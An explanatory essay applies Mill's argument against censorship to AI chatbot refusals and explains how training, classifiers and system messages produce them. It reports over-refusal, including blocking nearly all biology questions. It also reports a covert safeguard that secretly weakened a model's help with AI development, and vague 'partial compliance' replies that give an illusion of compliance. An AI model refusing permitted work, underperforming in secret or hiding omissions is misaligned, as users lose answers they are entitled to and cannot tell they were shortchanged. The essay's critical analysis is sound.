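# Mill's Argument Against Censorship and AI Models That Decline to Answer

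## What is an AI refusal, and what produces it?

An AI refusal is a response in which a model declines to provide an answer or text that it could have produced. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot refuse some requests because their developers want to prevent harm, obey the law or avoid giving offence. Critics call some of these refusals censorship. In *On Liberty* (1859), a classic argument against censorship, the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that silencing an opinion injures everyone who might have heard it. Whether his argument applies to a company's chatbot depends partly on what a refusal is and on who or what causes it.

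In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two publications about the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza. One was an article in the magazine +972 about Lavender, a system the army used to identify targets for assassination, according to the magazine's account as relayed by Fortune (2024). The other was a report from the SETA Foundation, a think tank. Both were free to read online. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and declined again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material without a warning or disclaimer.

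This is one user's test. Copilot gave a fuller reason only after more prompting, and a chatbot's account of why it stopped is weak evidence of the cause. But the facts were public, and three rival products provided them when Copilot would not. The test leaves open whether Copilot's user suffered the kind of loss Mill described or only the inconvenience of switching to another product.

Mill would have judged a refusal by its consequences. As a utilitarian, he held that acts and rules are right insofar as they promote happiness, with everyone's happiness counting equally. He would therefore have weighed the harm the answer would have done against the loss to the person who asked and to others who would have learned from it. On this view, a refusal is not wrong in itself, and a company's ownership of the model does not make the refusal right.

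### Where a refusal comes from

Developers can prevent an answer at several points, and the earliest is the choice of training text. A foundation model, the general AI model on which chatbots and other products run, first learns from a large body of text, and a developer can remove a topic from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the main collection. They then trained small research models from scratch on what remained. These models had little knowledge of the removed subject but did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore that knowledge. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

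Training text can also have gaps before a developer receives it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which Western models avoided topics prohibited in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not when they wrote in Traditional Chinese.

After this first stage, further training turns the model into an assistant. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of requests and suitable replies, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (or other models) judge which of several answers is better, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind. *Cannot or Should Not?* (Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies keep most of these datasets private, so outsiders know little about the refusals in them. It also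 describes an influential early project in which annotators picked the more helpful and less harmful reply without a clear list of what counted as unsafe. The model in effect learned an average of its raters' opinions about what was harmful.

OpenAI has published a more rule-bound method, which it used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, start with a written policy for each sensitive subject. They attach the policy to a user's request, have a reasoning model consult it and draft a reply, and use another model as a judge to discard drafts that break the rules. The new model then trains on the request and the reply with the policy text removed, so that it comes to apply a rulebook it no longer has in front of it. In a second stage each reply earns a reward

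r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a user asks about something risky. A complete and dangerous answer might score h = 1 and s = 0, and earn nothing. A curt refusal, at h = 0.1 and s = 1, earns 0.1. An answer that covers the subject in general terms and leaves out the dangerous detail might reach h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, and training pushes the model that way. This last kind of answer is a safe completion.

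OpenAI's earlier models had learned to either answer a request or refuse it, so phrasing mattered a great deal. Yuan and colleagues show the older model o3 receiving two requests for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered the first in full technical detail but gave a one-line refusal to the second, which was worded a little more bluntly. When GPT-5 received the first wording, it withheld the specifications and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

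A company that builds a product on a foundation model then adds its own instructions, which the model receives with each conversation. Microsoft (2026), in its transparency note for the consumer version of Copilot, calls these instructions the system message and gives the example of telling the model not to provide information "that could cause physical, emotional, or financial harm". Read literally, that would rule out much journalism, so a lot depends on how the model interprets it. Two products can therefore behave differently even when they use the same foundation model. Copilot uses models from OpenAI, among other developers, and OpenAI's own ChatGPT was one of the three chatbots that summarised the Lavender material.

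The last safeguard is a classifier, a program separate from the model that checks requests or answers and can block them. In Copilot, several input classifiers check the user's request, the conversation so far and the system message before the system decides which model should reply. If one of them blocks the request, the request never reaches a model that could answer it. Other classifiers check the finished response.

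These programs often check more than the question. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and its successor Fable 5.1, the checks cover files, search results and everything else the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that text the user never typed can set off a block. The same thing may have happened in the Copilot case, where the request for a summary was harmless but the article, about choosing people to kill, was full of violence. This is only a guess, because Microsoft's note dates from November 2026, after the test, and does not mention the incident. A separate Microsoft help page about Copilot in the workplace is more suggestive. It describes a filter on violence, hate speech and similar material that administrators can let their staff switch off, after which Copilot can summarise documents it had blocked. If a similar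 filter stopped El Touny, the model was able to summarise the article all along.

An account's past requests can matter too. If an account has recently sent many risky-looking questions about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request it makes to GPT-5.6 models, whatever the topic.

Classifiers also block harmless requests. This is called over-refusal when the developer's own rules would allow the request, and developers sometimes accept it deliberately, even though their users go without answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably benign. Two months later it redrew the boundary between blocked and allowed requests, which cut biology blocks by about 85% in its own tests.

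Companies increasingly layer these safeguards, but people who try to defeat them still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The layering also means that an ordinary user who gets a refusal can rarely tell which safeguard produced it.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

Chatbots also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to policy. Von Recum and colleagues collected more than 8,600 examples from public training datasets and sorted refusals into 16 categories. The main division is between "cannot" and "should not". El Touny uses a condensed version of their scheme.

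A model cannot comply if it has no means of producing the output, such as a picture from a text-only model, or if it lacks the skill, as with a very long calculation. It cannot answer a question that makes no sense. It may also lack the information because the event happened after its training, nobody knows the answer, or the user forgot to attach the document. In the "should not" categories, the model declines because the deploying company's instructions forbid the answer, or because the answer would break a law, expose someone's private life, spread knowledge that can do harm, or contain sexual, violent or offensive material.

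Only "should not" refusals raise the question of censorship. A model that has no information about last week's election censors nobody by failing to report the result. El Touny placed the Copilot block under three "should not" headings: a developer's rule, hazardous information and graphic content. Which of the three applies is guesswork. It is much safer to say that the block was a "should not" refusal, since summarising articles is one of Copilot's functions and three other chatbots managed it.

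Some requests fall into both categories, such as a request for an explicit image made to a model that cannot draw. The wording of a refusal is no guide either, because "I can't help with that" can express either inability or policy. In one of the sample refusals in Noels and colleagues, the chatbot replies that it has no access to actual data on people. This reads as an admission of ignorance, but they count it as a refusal, and they assume that refusals of this type come from how the developer fine-tuned the model.

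Data filtering further blurs the line between refusing to answer and being unable to. If a developer removes a subject from the training text because the model should not discuss it, the model lacks the knowledge to answer questions about it. By the strict definition, the model is not refusing, but a person still decided that its users should not get the answer from it. Anyone who objects to the refusal has the same reason to object to the filter, which is harder to detect.

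### What the user sees

Only some forms of refusal are explicit. For example, a user might ask how thieves steal modern cars without the key, which is dangerous to explain, and whether manufacturers were slow to stop them, which is disputed. A full answer would explain the methods and report the dispute. The table gives invented examples of what the user might get instead.

| Form | A possible reply | Can the user notice? |
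|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't help with ways of stealing cars." A reason or an alternative may follow. | Yes |
| Fixed message or error | "This content can't be shown." | Yes, though seldom the reason |
| Safe completion | Thieves pick up the signal of a key inside the house and relay it to the car. Critics say manufacturers reacted slowly; manufacturers dispute this. The reply states that it leaves out how to build the equipment. | Yes, if the reply mentions the gap |
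| Partial answer | "Thieves use various electronic methods, and owners should take sensible precautions." | Only by expecting more |
| Silent omission | A clear account of relay theft with good advice for owners, and not a word about the criticism of manufacturers. | Hardly ever, without knowing the subject already |

Noels and colleagues assume that fixed messages and errors usually indicate a classifier or similar filter. They identify a fixed message by finding the same text in reply to many different questions. Open refusals that the model writes itself vary more and tend to be chattier. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbots typically apologize and then instruct the user about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Fable 5 adds a hybrid in which a less capable Claude model usually takes over the question after a block, under a label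 naming that model.

A safe completion can differ from a silent omission by only one sentence telling the reader what is missing. The GPT-5 reply about pyrotechnics opened with such a sentence. But Yuan and colleagues define a safe completion by the safety of its content, and that definition does not require the model to mention what it left out.

Developers have a commercial reason to leave out refusal wording. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate chatbot replies that ranged from flat refusal to full compliance. People liked full answers best. Among the alternatives, they preferred "partial compliance", a vague, general reply with no refusal wording, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The researchers recommend it, and they also describe it as creating "an illusion of compliance". They found that current models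 seldom answer this way unprompted. A developer who trained only for user satisfaction could easily change that, and users would then be less likely to recognise when a model had refused.

Anthropic briefly went further. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model was released with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its help with building advanced AI systems without telling the user. The company estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic disclosed the practice only in a paragraph of a 319-page technical document, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers objected within hours. Many of them could have accepted a limit, but users who don't know that a tool is doing worse work have no reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic apologised and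 made the safeguard visible, and its help page now lists such requests among those that lead to a labelled switch of model.

Where no such document exists, outsiders have to find omissions by comparing models' answers. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models, in up to six languages, to describe 2,371 political figures, and recorded whether each description mentioned such things as human-rights work or accusations of war crimes. If enough models mentioned a fact, they counted its absence from another model's description as an omission. This method cannot detect the omission of a fact that most developers suppress. It also cannot distinguish deliberate omissions from accidental ones, as Noels and colleagues acknowledge. They say they use the word "censorship" loosely, without requiring intent.

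## What did Mill argue against silencing opinion?

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that neither a government nor the public has the right to silence an opinion, even if everyone else disagrees with the one person who holds it and that person is wrong.

Mill argued that silencing an opinion mainly harms the people who would have heard it. Because other people can learn from an opinion, suppressing it is more than a private wrong to its owner. It robs everyone, including people not yet born, and especially those who disagree with the opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* illustrates this with a ban on Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead, and the people with the gravest complaint are the living adults who might have read the book. Because the argument rests on harm to listeners, it can apply to chatbots without anyone deciding whether a chatbot has opinions or an interest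 in expressing them.

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill sets out a more general rule, now known as the harm principle, that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Others may argue or plead with a person for their own good, but may not use force. Mill excluded children, and also whole peoples whom he judged too "backward" to improve through discussion. He based the rule on happiness rather than natural rights. He meant "utility in the largest sense", which includes the lasting interests of people as beings who can learn and improve.

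Mill does not defend free speech by arguing that words are harmless and therefore protected by his harm principle. Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, notes that harm is conspicuously absent from the second chapter of *On Liberty*, and infers that Mill did not believe discussion to be harmless. But Dale Miller thinks Mill regarded discussion as harmless to others in the great majority of cases, according to Turner (2021) in *Introduction*, an overview of recent work on Mill and free speech. If Macleod is right, Mill has to show in the second chapter that discussion deserves protection despite the harm it sometimes does.

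### Four reasons to let an opinion be heard

Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true. An Athenian court condemned Socrates to death for impiety and for corrupting the young, and Mill thinks the judges honestly believed him guilty. They were respectable men who shared the moral feelings of their time, so the example should worry respectable people now. Mill adds that nobody can count on the truth to survive suppression. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Truth's only advantage, he thinks, is that somebody will probably rediscover it, perhaps centuries later.

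More often, Mill thinks, the silenced opinion is partly true. Educated people in the eighteenth century admired their own civilisation almost without reservation, until Rousseau attacked it. Mill thinks they were nearer the truth than Rousseau but still needed him, because his exaggerations contained something they had missed about the value of a simple life and the harm of an artificial one. A rule that admitted only accurate opinions would have excluded him. Mill also thinks open conflict between half-truths does less damage than "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth, since people who hear both sides can still correct themselves. A chatbot's silent omissions are close to this kind of suppression.

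Mill argues that even if the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. He writes, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He makes an exception for geometry, where all the argument is on one side and a student needs only the proof. In science, there is usually a rival explanation of the same facts. Someone who believes that the earth goes round the sun, but cannot say why the opposite theory fails, does not understand the belief. In morals and politics, most of the case for any opinion consists of answers to its rivals.

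Mill also argued that people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from teachers who supply the refutations along with them. By this standard, a chatbot's neutral summary of an unpopular view is a poor substitute for hearing its defenders. But where real opponents have disappeared, Mill wanted teachers to find "some contrivance", like Plato's dialogues, that would press the difficulties on a student as an eager opponent would. A chatbot could serve this purpose quite well by arguing the other side when asked, and students lose that benefit when it declines.

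Mill's last argument is that an unchallenged belief can lose its meaning as well as its grounds. He gives the example of Christians of his day, who sincerely believed that the poor are blessed and that they should give their coat to anyone who took their cloak. Hardly one in a thousand, he says, lived by these maxims. Most followed the custom of their class or country in deciding how far to obey. The early Christians, who had to defend their creed against a hostile world, felt its force much more strongly.

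The evidence for this last claim is weak. The early Christians were mostly converts who had chosen a dangerous religion, and they would probably have been more committed than people who inherited it, with or without debate. Mill admits that there are other causes, and that people fully grasp some truths only through painful experience. His argument about understanding is stronger, because anyone can test it by trying to defend a familiar belief against a competent opponent.

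### The assumption of infallibility

Mill writes that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". He means that people assume they are infallible when they decide a question for others without letting them hear the other side. Readers often take this as a charge of arrogance, but a person can feel completely certain without making that assumption.

Mill considers the objection that governments may suppress an opinion they have good reason to think false, just as they may levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgment. He answers that acting on a belief differs from protecting it against refutation. People are entitled to act on a belief that has survived every attempt to disprove it, but forbidding those attempts destroys the reason for relying on it. He applies this even to Newton's physics, which people could not be so sure of if nobody had been free to question it.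 Turner argues that people who restrict discussion indefinitely claim to know better than those who will have to decide the matter later, and who may have learned more by then.

Defenders of refusals today tend to say that an opinion is dangerous, which seems to avoid judging whether it is true. Mill had met this defence in discussions of religion, where people argued that society would collapse without certain beliefs. He replied that "The usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion", and so is as open to dispute and as much in need of discussion as the opinion itself. People also can't judge a belief's usefulness separately from its truth, because whether it is true affects whether it is good for people to hold it. A censor who lets a heretic argue that a doctrine is harmless, but not that it is true, therefore excludes the heretic's best argument.

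Mill's example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and philosopher, who persecuted the Christians because he believed their religion would dissolve the ties that held society together. Few rulers have had better grounds for trusting their own judgment. Mill thinks he made a tragic mistake, and that no one should punish opinions for the good of society without first claiming to be wiser than he was.

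The reply is strong against suppressing beliefs. A developer might stop its chatbot from presenting the case against compulsory vaccination because it thinks the case discourages people from getting vaccinated. Whether that protects anyone depends partly on whether the case is sound, which users can't judge without hearing it. The reply is much weaker against withholding dangerous techniques, because people can argue openly and fully about whether a recipe for nerve gas should be public without seeing the recipe.

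### The popular version and the full argument

People who invoke Mill against refusals usually have something shorter in mind:

1. Withholding information prevents people from forming true beliefs.
2. True beliefs promote happiness.
3. Therefore, withholding information reduces happiness.

This argument is reasonable, but it protects less than Mill did because it gives no protection to false opinions. If only true beliefs count, a censor who removes a popular error and leaves people believing the truth has helped them. Mill thinks the censor has damaged their understanding. On Macleod's account of the chapter, knowledge means a true belief that a person can connect with its grounds and consequences and defend against objections. The short version also protects more than Mill did, because it applies to information of every sort and so covers the nerve-gas recipe as readily as a criticism of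 the government.

It also treats the loss as belonging to one person at a time. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, emphasises that Mill was concerned with public opinion. In Mill's reading of history, whether a society flourished or stagnated depended on what average people believed and whether they could correct those beliefs. Even if a single user loses very little by not getting an answer, a society may lose a good deal more when the same argument is missing from millions of conversations.

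A version closer to the text would run as follows.

1. People's beliefs are often wrong or incomplete, and people correct them through experience and discussion together.
2. Discussion does this work only if people can hear any opinion, including false ones, from those who hold it.
3. Silencing an opinion therefore costs people a truth, part of a truth, or their grasp of a truth they already have.
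4. A society's long-run well-being depends so heavily on correcting and understanding its beliefs that this cost outweighs the harm opinions do.
5. So neither a government nor society at large should silence an opinion.

The first two premises are empirical. Much of the fourth is too, but it also includes a judgment about what well-being is. The third assumes that the silencing succeeds, so that people do not hear the opinion from someone else.

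Mill supports the fourth premise with three periods when Europeans rejected intellectual authority: the years after the Reformation, the later eighteenth century, and the Germany of Goethe and Fichte. He traces every improvement in European thought and institutions to one of them. This is weak evidence by modern standards because he chose the cases himself and doesn't compare them with equally free periods that achieved little.

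There is better evidence for the first two premises, but not all of it favours Mill. In *A Defense of Mill’s Argument for the “Practical Inseparability” of the Liberties*, the philosopher Daniel Jacobson says the argument works only if people are conformists who notice evidence for what they already believe and avoid evidence against it. He cites psychological research on conformity and confirmation bias suggesting that people are like this, and concludes that they need dissenters around them for their beliefs to be justified. That seems right, but people who discount contrary evidence may also discount the dissenters, so the same research gives a reason to doubt how well Mill's remedy works.

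The second premise also applies to people who never examine the arguments themselves. Most beliefs rest on the word of experts, and Mill considers whether it is enough for experts to know the objections. He answers that experts still need somebody who is free to raise the objections and to say when the answers are unsatisfactory. Jacobson likewise argues that expert testimony is reliable only if the institutions behind it tolerate dissent.

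### Opinions, instructions and private facts

Blasi thinks Mill deliberately called his chapter "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion" rather than "Of the Liberty of Speech". Only thought and discussion receive what Mill calls absolute freedom. Under the harm principle, society may restrict other communication when it harms others and the restriction would do more good than harm.

Macleod infers what counts as discussion from the structure of Mill's argument. Mill considers opinions that are true, false or partly true, and concludes that people should be free to discuss any opinion. The conclusion follows only if those cases cover every opinion, so discussion must consist in stating and considering claims that can be true or false. Discussion includes moral claims, which Mill thought open to evidence and argument. It also includes some things that are neither true nor false themselves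 but help people think about a claim. Macleod's example is a James Gillray cartoon of Pitt and Napoleon carving up the globe like a plum pudding, which made a point about imperial ambition. A satirical poem that a user requests from a chatbot could also qualify. Burning a flag would not, although Mill's next chapter, on individuality, gives self-expression separate, weaker protection.

Mill uses an example to show where the freedom to express an opinion ends. A newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. But society may punish someone who delivers the same opinion to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house, or hands it round there on a placard. Mill says that expressing it in front of the mob amounts to "a positive instigation to some mischievous act".

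Mill would let a newspaper print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow punishment for making the same claim to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. Blasi argues that the distinction depends on the function of the words, which outside the house is to start an attack, rather than how much harm they do. He points out that Mill never asks which version would do more harm, though a newspaper reaches many more people. Jacobson reaches a similar conclusion by comparing incitement with other acts that people perform by speaking, such as fraud. He adds that Mill included the slogan that private property is robbery in the same passage and wanted the press free to print it, even though he thought the poor as well as the rich would suffer if people believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another explanation, which is that the mob leaves no time for anyone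 to answer the speaker before the harm occurs.

These readings differ more over how firm the protection is than over the corn dealer. Jacobson takes "absolute" literally. He reads Mill as a rule utilitarian, who asked which moral rules would do most for human well-being if people accepted them. On this reading, Mill treated the most important of those rules as rights that a calculation in a single case cannot override. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop is harmed but has no right to protection from that harm. Likewise, nobody has a right to protection from the harm that comes when others are persuaded of a bad idea. So falsity, immorality and harmfulness are never sufficient grounds for censoring an opinion.

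Macleod disagrees, arguing that knowledge is one valuable end among several, and that showing a practice serves it does not prove the practice should always be allowed. Experiments on human beings, for example, might also add to knowledge. Mill wrote elsewhere that every practical rule has exceptions, and that happiness must be the standard for choosing between valuable ends when they conflict. Turner has collected cases in which Mill accepted restrictions on expressing an opinion, including instigating treason, threatening the public peace, offending against public decency, and publishing true but private accusations.

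Turner's list is a problem for the view that Mill protects every expression of opinion. It is less of a problem for Jacobson, who applies absolute protection only to professing and discussing opinions and treats libel as a separate problem. Macleod's reading seems better on the wider evidence, but the practical difference is small for most opinions, since Macleod also expects exceptions to be rare. The two readings differ over an opinion that is sincerely argued but demonstrably leads to serious harm. On Jacobson's reading, Mill would forbid suppressing it outright, while on Macleod's he would weigh the harm against the value of knowledge, which counts for a great deal. Mill's footnote on killing tyrants gives some idea of how strict he could be. He says anyone may defend the doctrine, but society may punish a person for urging a particular killing only if an attempt has followed and there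 is a probable connection between the two.

In the earlier example of keyless car theft, the criticism of the manufacturers is plainly discussion in Mill's sense, and so was the article that Copilot would not summarise. On Blasi's reading, instructions for building the thieves' equipment fall outside the protected category, because communications of "an immediately functional nature" get only the case-by-case protection of the harm principle. Macleod's definition is less help here, because "This circuit will relay the signal" can be true or false and so might count as discussion. In that case, only some competing good, such as security, would justify withholding it. On either account, the instructions do not have the protection that the criticism has. Mill himself discusses the sale of poisons in a separate chapter, where he is concerned with preventing crime and accidents.

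Mill's argument still applies to technical subjects in general. He claims freedom of opinion on "all subjects, practical or speculative, scientific, moral, or theological". A user can't judge whether the manufacturers were negligent without knowing roughly how the thefts work. A developer that blocked every answer about car security would therefore suppress part of the discussion along with the instructions.

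Private facts are a clearer exception. In an 1834 article on press law, which both Macleod and Turner cite, Mill opposed letting newspapers accuse people of discreditable private acts, even when the accusations were true. He did not extend this objection to conduct that bears on a person's public character. His position supports a chatbot that declines to reveal a neighbour's love affairs, but not one that declines to discuss a minister's bribes.

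### Social tyranny

Mill thought that social stigma threatened opinion in the England of 1859 more than the law did. The law could still be harsh. In 1857 a court in Cornwall sentenced Thomas Pooley to twenty-one months in prison for offensive words about Christianity, some written on a gate, though he received a pardon that December. But Mill thought that such penalties mattered chiefly because they reinforced the stigma. He called the pressure of prevailing opinion "a social tyranny more formidable than many kinds of political oppression", because it leaves people fewer means of escape.

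Mill argues that social intolerance silences people through fear. Those who depend on the good will of others for their living keep heretical views to themselves, because the threat of losing a livelihood is as effective as the threat of prison. Bad views then survive along with good ones, since nobody examines them thoroughly. Mill thinks the worst damage is to people who are not heretics, because they learn not to follow a line of thought that might lead to a disreputable conclusion.

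This is why a company's ownership of a chatbot is not enough to dismiss a complaint about it. Blasi considers Mill's attention to private power one of the least dated parts of the book, since a dominant social media platform can now shape public opinion at least as much as the law does. But Mill's argument does not condemn every private rule about speech. His target was society acting collectively to enforce prevailing opinion, and Blasi notes that Mill says nothing about schools or workplaces that restrict discussion so they can do their own specialised work. A bank's customer-service chatbot that will not talk about abortion seems to fit this description, but it is harder to apply to a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, particularly if the assistant declines to discuss whatever most people find disreputable.

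Mill wanted the public to use some social pressure, condemning anyone who argues dishonestly or maliciously, whichever side they take, and honouring those who state their opponents' case fairly. He warned that people seldom apply such standards evenly. They call for moderate language from critics of the accepted view but excuse abuse from its defenders. By this standard, a chatbot could reasonably decline to write insults for any side, but it should not decline only for the side its developers dislike.

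### Does discussion still work as Mill supposed?

A common objection is that free discussion does not lead people to the truth. Jason Stanley (2019), in *What John Stuart Mill Got Wrong about Freedom of Speech*, an essay drawn from his book *How Fascism Works*, argues that when conspiracy theories dominate politics, "citizens no longer have a common reality" as a background for debate, and they choose sides by tribal loyalty, grievance or entertainment value. His examples include the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged account of a Jewish plot to rule the world. He also argues that Mill assumes speakers try to tell the truth and persuade one another with facts, according to e-flux Conversations' *What Are the Limits of Freedom of Speech?* Quillette's *What Defenders and Critics Get Wrong about the 'Marketplace of Ideas'* (2019) reports that he thinks the marketplace of ideas works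 only for speech that describes the world.

An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books traces the image of a marketplace of ideas to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, not Mill. Holmes wrote in 1919 that the best test of truth is an idea's power to win acceptance "in the competition of the market". Mill had influenced Holmes, but did not himself treat acceptance as a test of truth. He thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred were incapable of judging any difficult matter, and that the less popular of two rival opinions usually deserved more encouragement. He also admitted that the freest discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and placed his hopes in calmer bystanders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Mill thought open discussion finds truth more reliably than an arbiter who suppresses whatever looks false, though it does not guarantee truth.

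That answers the charge that Mill thought reason always wins, but it does not fully answer Stanley, who argues that some speech destroys the conditions under which discussion can correct anything. One possible reply is that deliberate lies are not discussion in Mill's sense, which is why Blasi leaves disinformation outside the protected category. But many people who repeat a conspiracy theory believe it. Mill observed that people constantly suppress facts and misstate their opponents' views in good faith, and he thought the law could not interfere with them. Stanley's objection therefore remains as an empirical claim that, in some conditions, letting sincere believers speak may leave public opinion harder to correct. Even then, someone would have to decide which theories to suppress, and Mill's doubts about such a judge would still apply.

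Blasi adds several changes that Mill could not have foreseen. Ideas now spread too fast and in too many messages for most people to examine them. The companies that decide what people see select for clicks rather than accuracy. Audiences can avoid the strongest challenges to their beliefs more easily than Mill's contemporaries could. Speakers can drown out an opponent with floods of messages, organise mass harassment, or use anonymous accounts and bots to give a false impression of public opinion. A demagogue no longer has to persuade many people, since a tiny fraction of a huge audience may be enough to cause violence.

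Blasi still thinks the argument survives. Technology has also given new voices an audience and made knowledge much easier to find. Harassment, like disinformation, is not discussion, so society may restrict it without limiting the discussion Mill protected. Flooding and distraction are harder to deal with because sincere opinions can produce both, and Blasi relies on audiences learning to resist them. He argues that the ideal of an open mind matters more when people find it harder to keep one.

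Some of these problems look different when the speaker is a chatbot. A developer can have the chatbot decline to write a thousand comments under invented names, which would help with flooding, and still have it answer questions about the opinion those comments express.

The tiny fraction of a demagogue's audience who are dangerous is the hardest item on the list for Mill, because it changes how much harm free discussion can do, and his second chapter barely considers harm. Blasi infers that Mill thought the benefits were so much larger that he saw no need to count the harms. That may have been right for a newspaper in 1859. Whether it is right for a chatbot with a billion users depends a good deal on whether the few dangerous users would get an argument they could have read elsewhere or a working method they could not otherwise have found.

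## Can declining to answer be censorship?

People who call a refusal censorship often define the word differently from people who disagree. Older definitions centre on officials. According to NYU's reference entry *Censorship*, the word comes from the Latin *censor*, a Roman official who took the census and supervised public morals. Oklahoma State University's *Defining Censorship* quotes the Columbia Encyclopedia, which defines censorship as "official prohibition or restriction" of expression and adds that a powerful private group may "occasionally" impose it. By that definition, a company's chatbot declining to answer is at best a marginal case of censorship.

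In *Private Censorship*, the philosopher J. P. Messina (2023) observes that most complaints about censorship today concern private bodies. His definition of censorship does not mention government and covers "the attempted suppression of expressive content" on the grounds that the content is dangerous, threatens moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or hurts the material interests of whoever is suppressing it. A developer that stopped its chatbot from criticising a religion for fear of losing customers would easily meet this definition.

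The philosopher Oliver Traldi (2024), in *Does it take a government to censor?*, thinks the part of Messina's definition about material interests is too broad. The editor of a gardening magazine might drop an article on identity politics because subscribers want to read about flowers, while the editor of a political magazine might drop a similar article because subscribers can't stand its opinions. Both editors are protecting their income, so both are censors by Messina's definition, but only the political editor seems to be doing what people worry about. One way to repair the definition is to count a material interest only when it depends on which opinion the content expresses. The gardening editor would then not be a censor, because the magazine's subscribers would object to an article from either side.

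The word "dangerous" causes similar trouble because it covers both a pamphlet that might win people over to a bad cause and a recipe for nerve gas. This matters because Messina treats censorship as morally dubious from the start, as Friedland notes in *Caveat Censor*, a review of the book.

Andrew I. Cohen and Andrew J. Cohen, in a chapter of *New Directions in the Ethics and Politics of Speech* (2023), avoid this problem by treating "censorship" as a morally neutral word. They define it as intentionally suppressing, denying or withholding someone's liberty to express themselves or communicate. This definition covers a person who hangs up on a telemarketer and a journal editor who rejects a manuscript. They think private censorship is usually permissible, so on their view a developer could admit to censorship without admitting to any wrong. But critics of refusals mean the word as an accusation,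 and a definition that includes hanging up on a telemarketer can't show whether the accusation is fair.

Researchers who study chatbots tend to define censorship by topic. Noels and colleagues call an explicit refusal to answer on a political topic "hard censorship", and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) likewise counts refusals as censorship when they suppress politically sensitive content. This makes refusals easier to count, but the topic is a poor guide to whether anyone has been censored. A model that declines to forge ballot papers is refusing a political request, yet it censors nobody. It looks much more like censorship if a model won't discuss a drug's side effects because the manufacturer advertises with the developer, even though the subject isn't political. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek,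 comes closer by distinguishing harmful content from content left out to serve an institution's interests.

The most useful account of censorship for judging refusals looks at the purpose of a restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of theories on which a state wrongs its citizens when it decides for them which messages they should hear. A night-time noise curfew may silence a political speech, but that isn't why the state imposes it. A ban on burning draft cards is an affront to free speech if it aims to limit the views people encounter, but probably not if it is part of a general rule against fires in public. The theories concern states, but the distinction applies to anyone with enough power over what people hear. The same refusal, "I can't help with that", could therefore be censorship in one case and reasonable caution in another, depending on its purpose.

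### No author is silenced

In July 2025 Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". He was talking about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025). If he is right, a refusal doesn't seem to silence anyone, because the chatbot has no right to speak and the user remains free to ask.

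Many philosophers would agree about the chatbot, and Brown (2026) surveys the reasons in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*. One is that only conscious beings can have interests, and therefore rights, of their own, and current AI systems probably aren't conscious, though some philosophers think nobody can be confident about that. Another is Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's argument that a chatbot cannot even make assertions. People who assert falsehoods lose credibility, which is bad for them, but a chatbot is no worse off when people stop trusting it.

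But censorship can also wrong listeners. Marx is dead, yet a ban on *Capital* would wrong its living readers. A defender of refusals might reply that *Capital* at least had an author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case without an author, in which a state bans watching sunsets because it disapproves of the thoughts they might inspire. Some theorists think even this would raise a free speech problem, since the state would be trying to control how people form their beliefs. A chatbot's answers affect people's beliefs far more directly than sunsets do.

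American law has recognised listeners too. The United States refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom a university had invited to a colloquium. In 1972 the Supreme Court acknowledged that the refusal affected the rights of the Americans who wanted to hear him, but upheld it. According to Brown, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes that restricting speech people say they want to hear always needs an adequate justification, even if the source has no rights.

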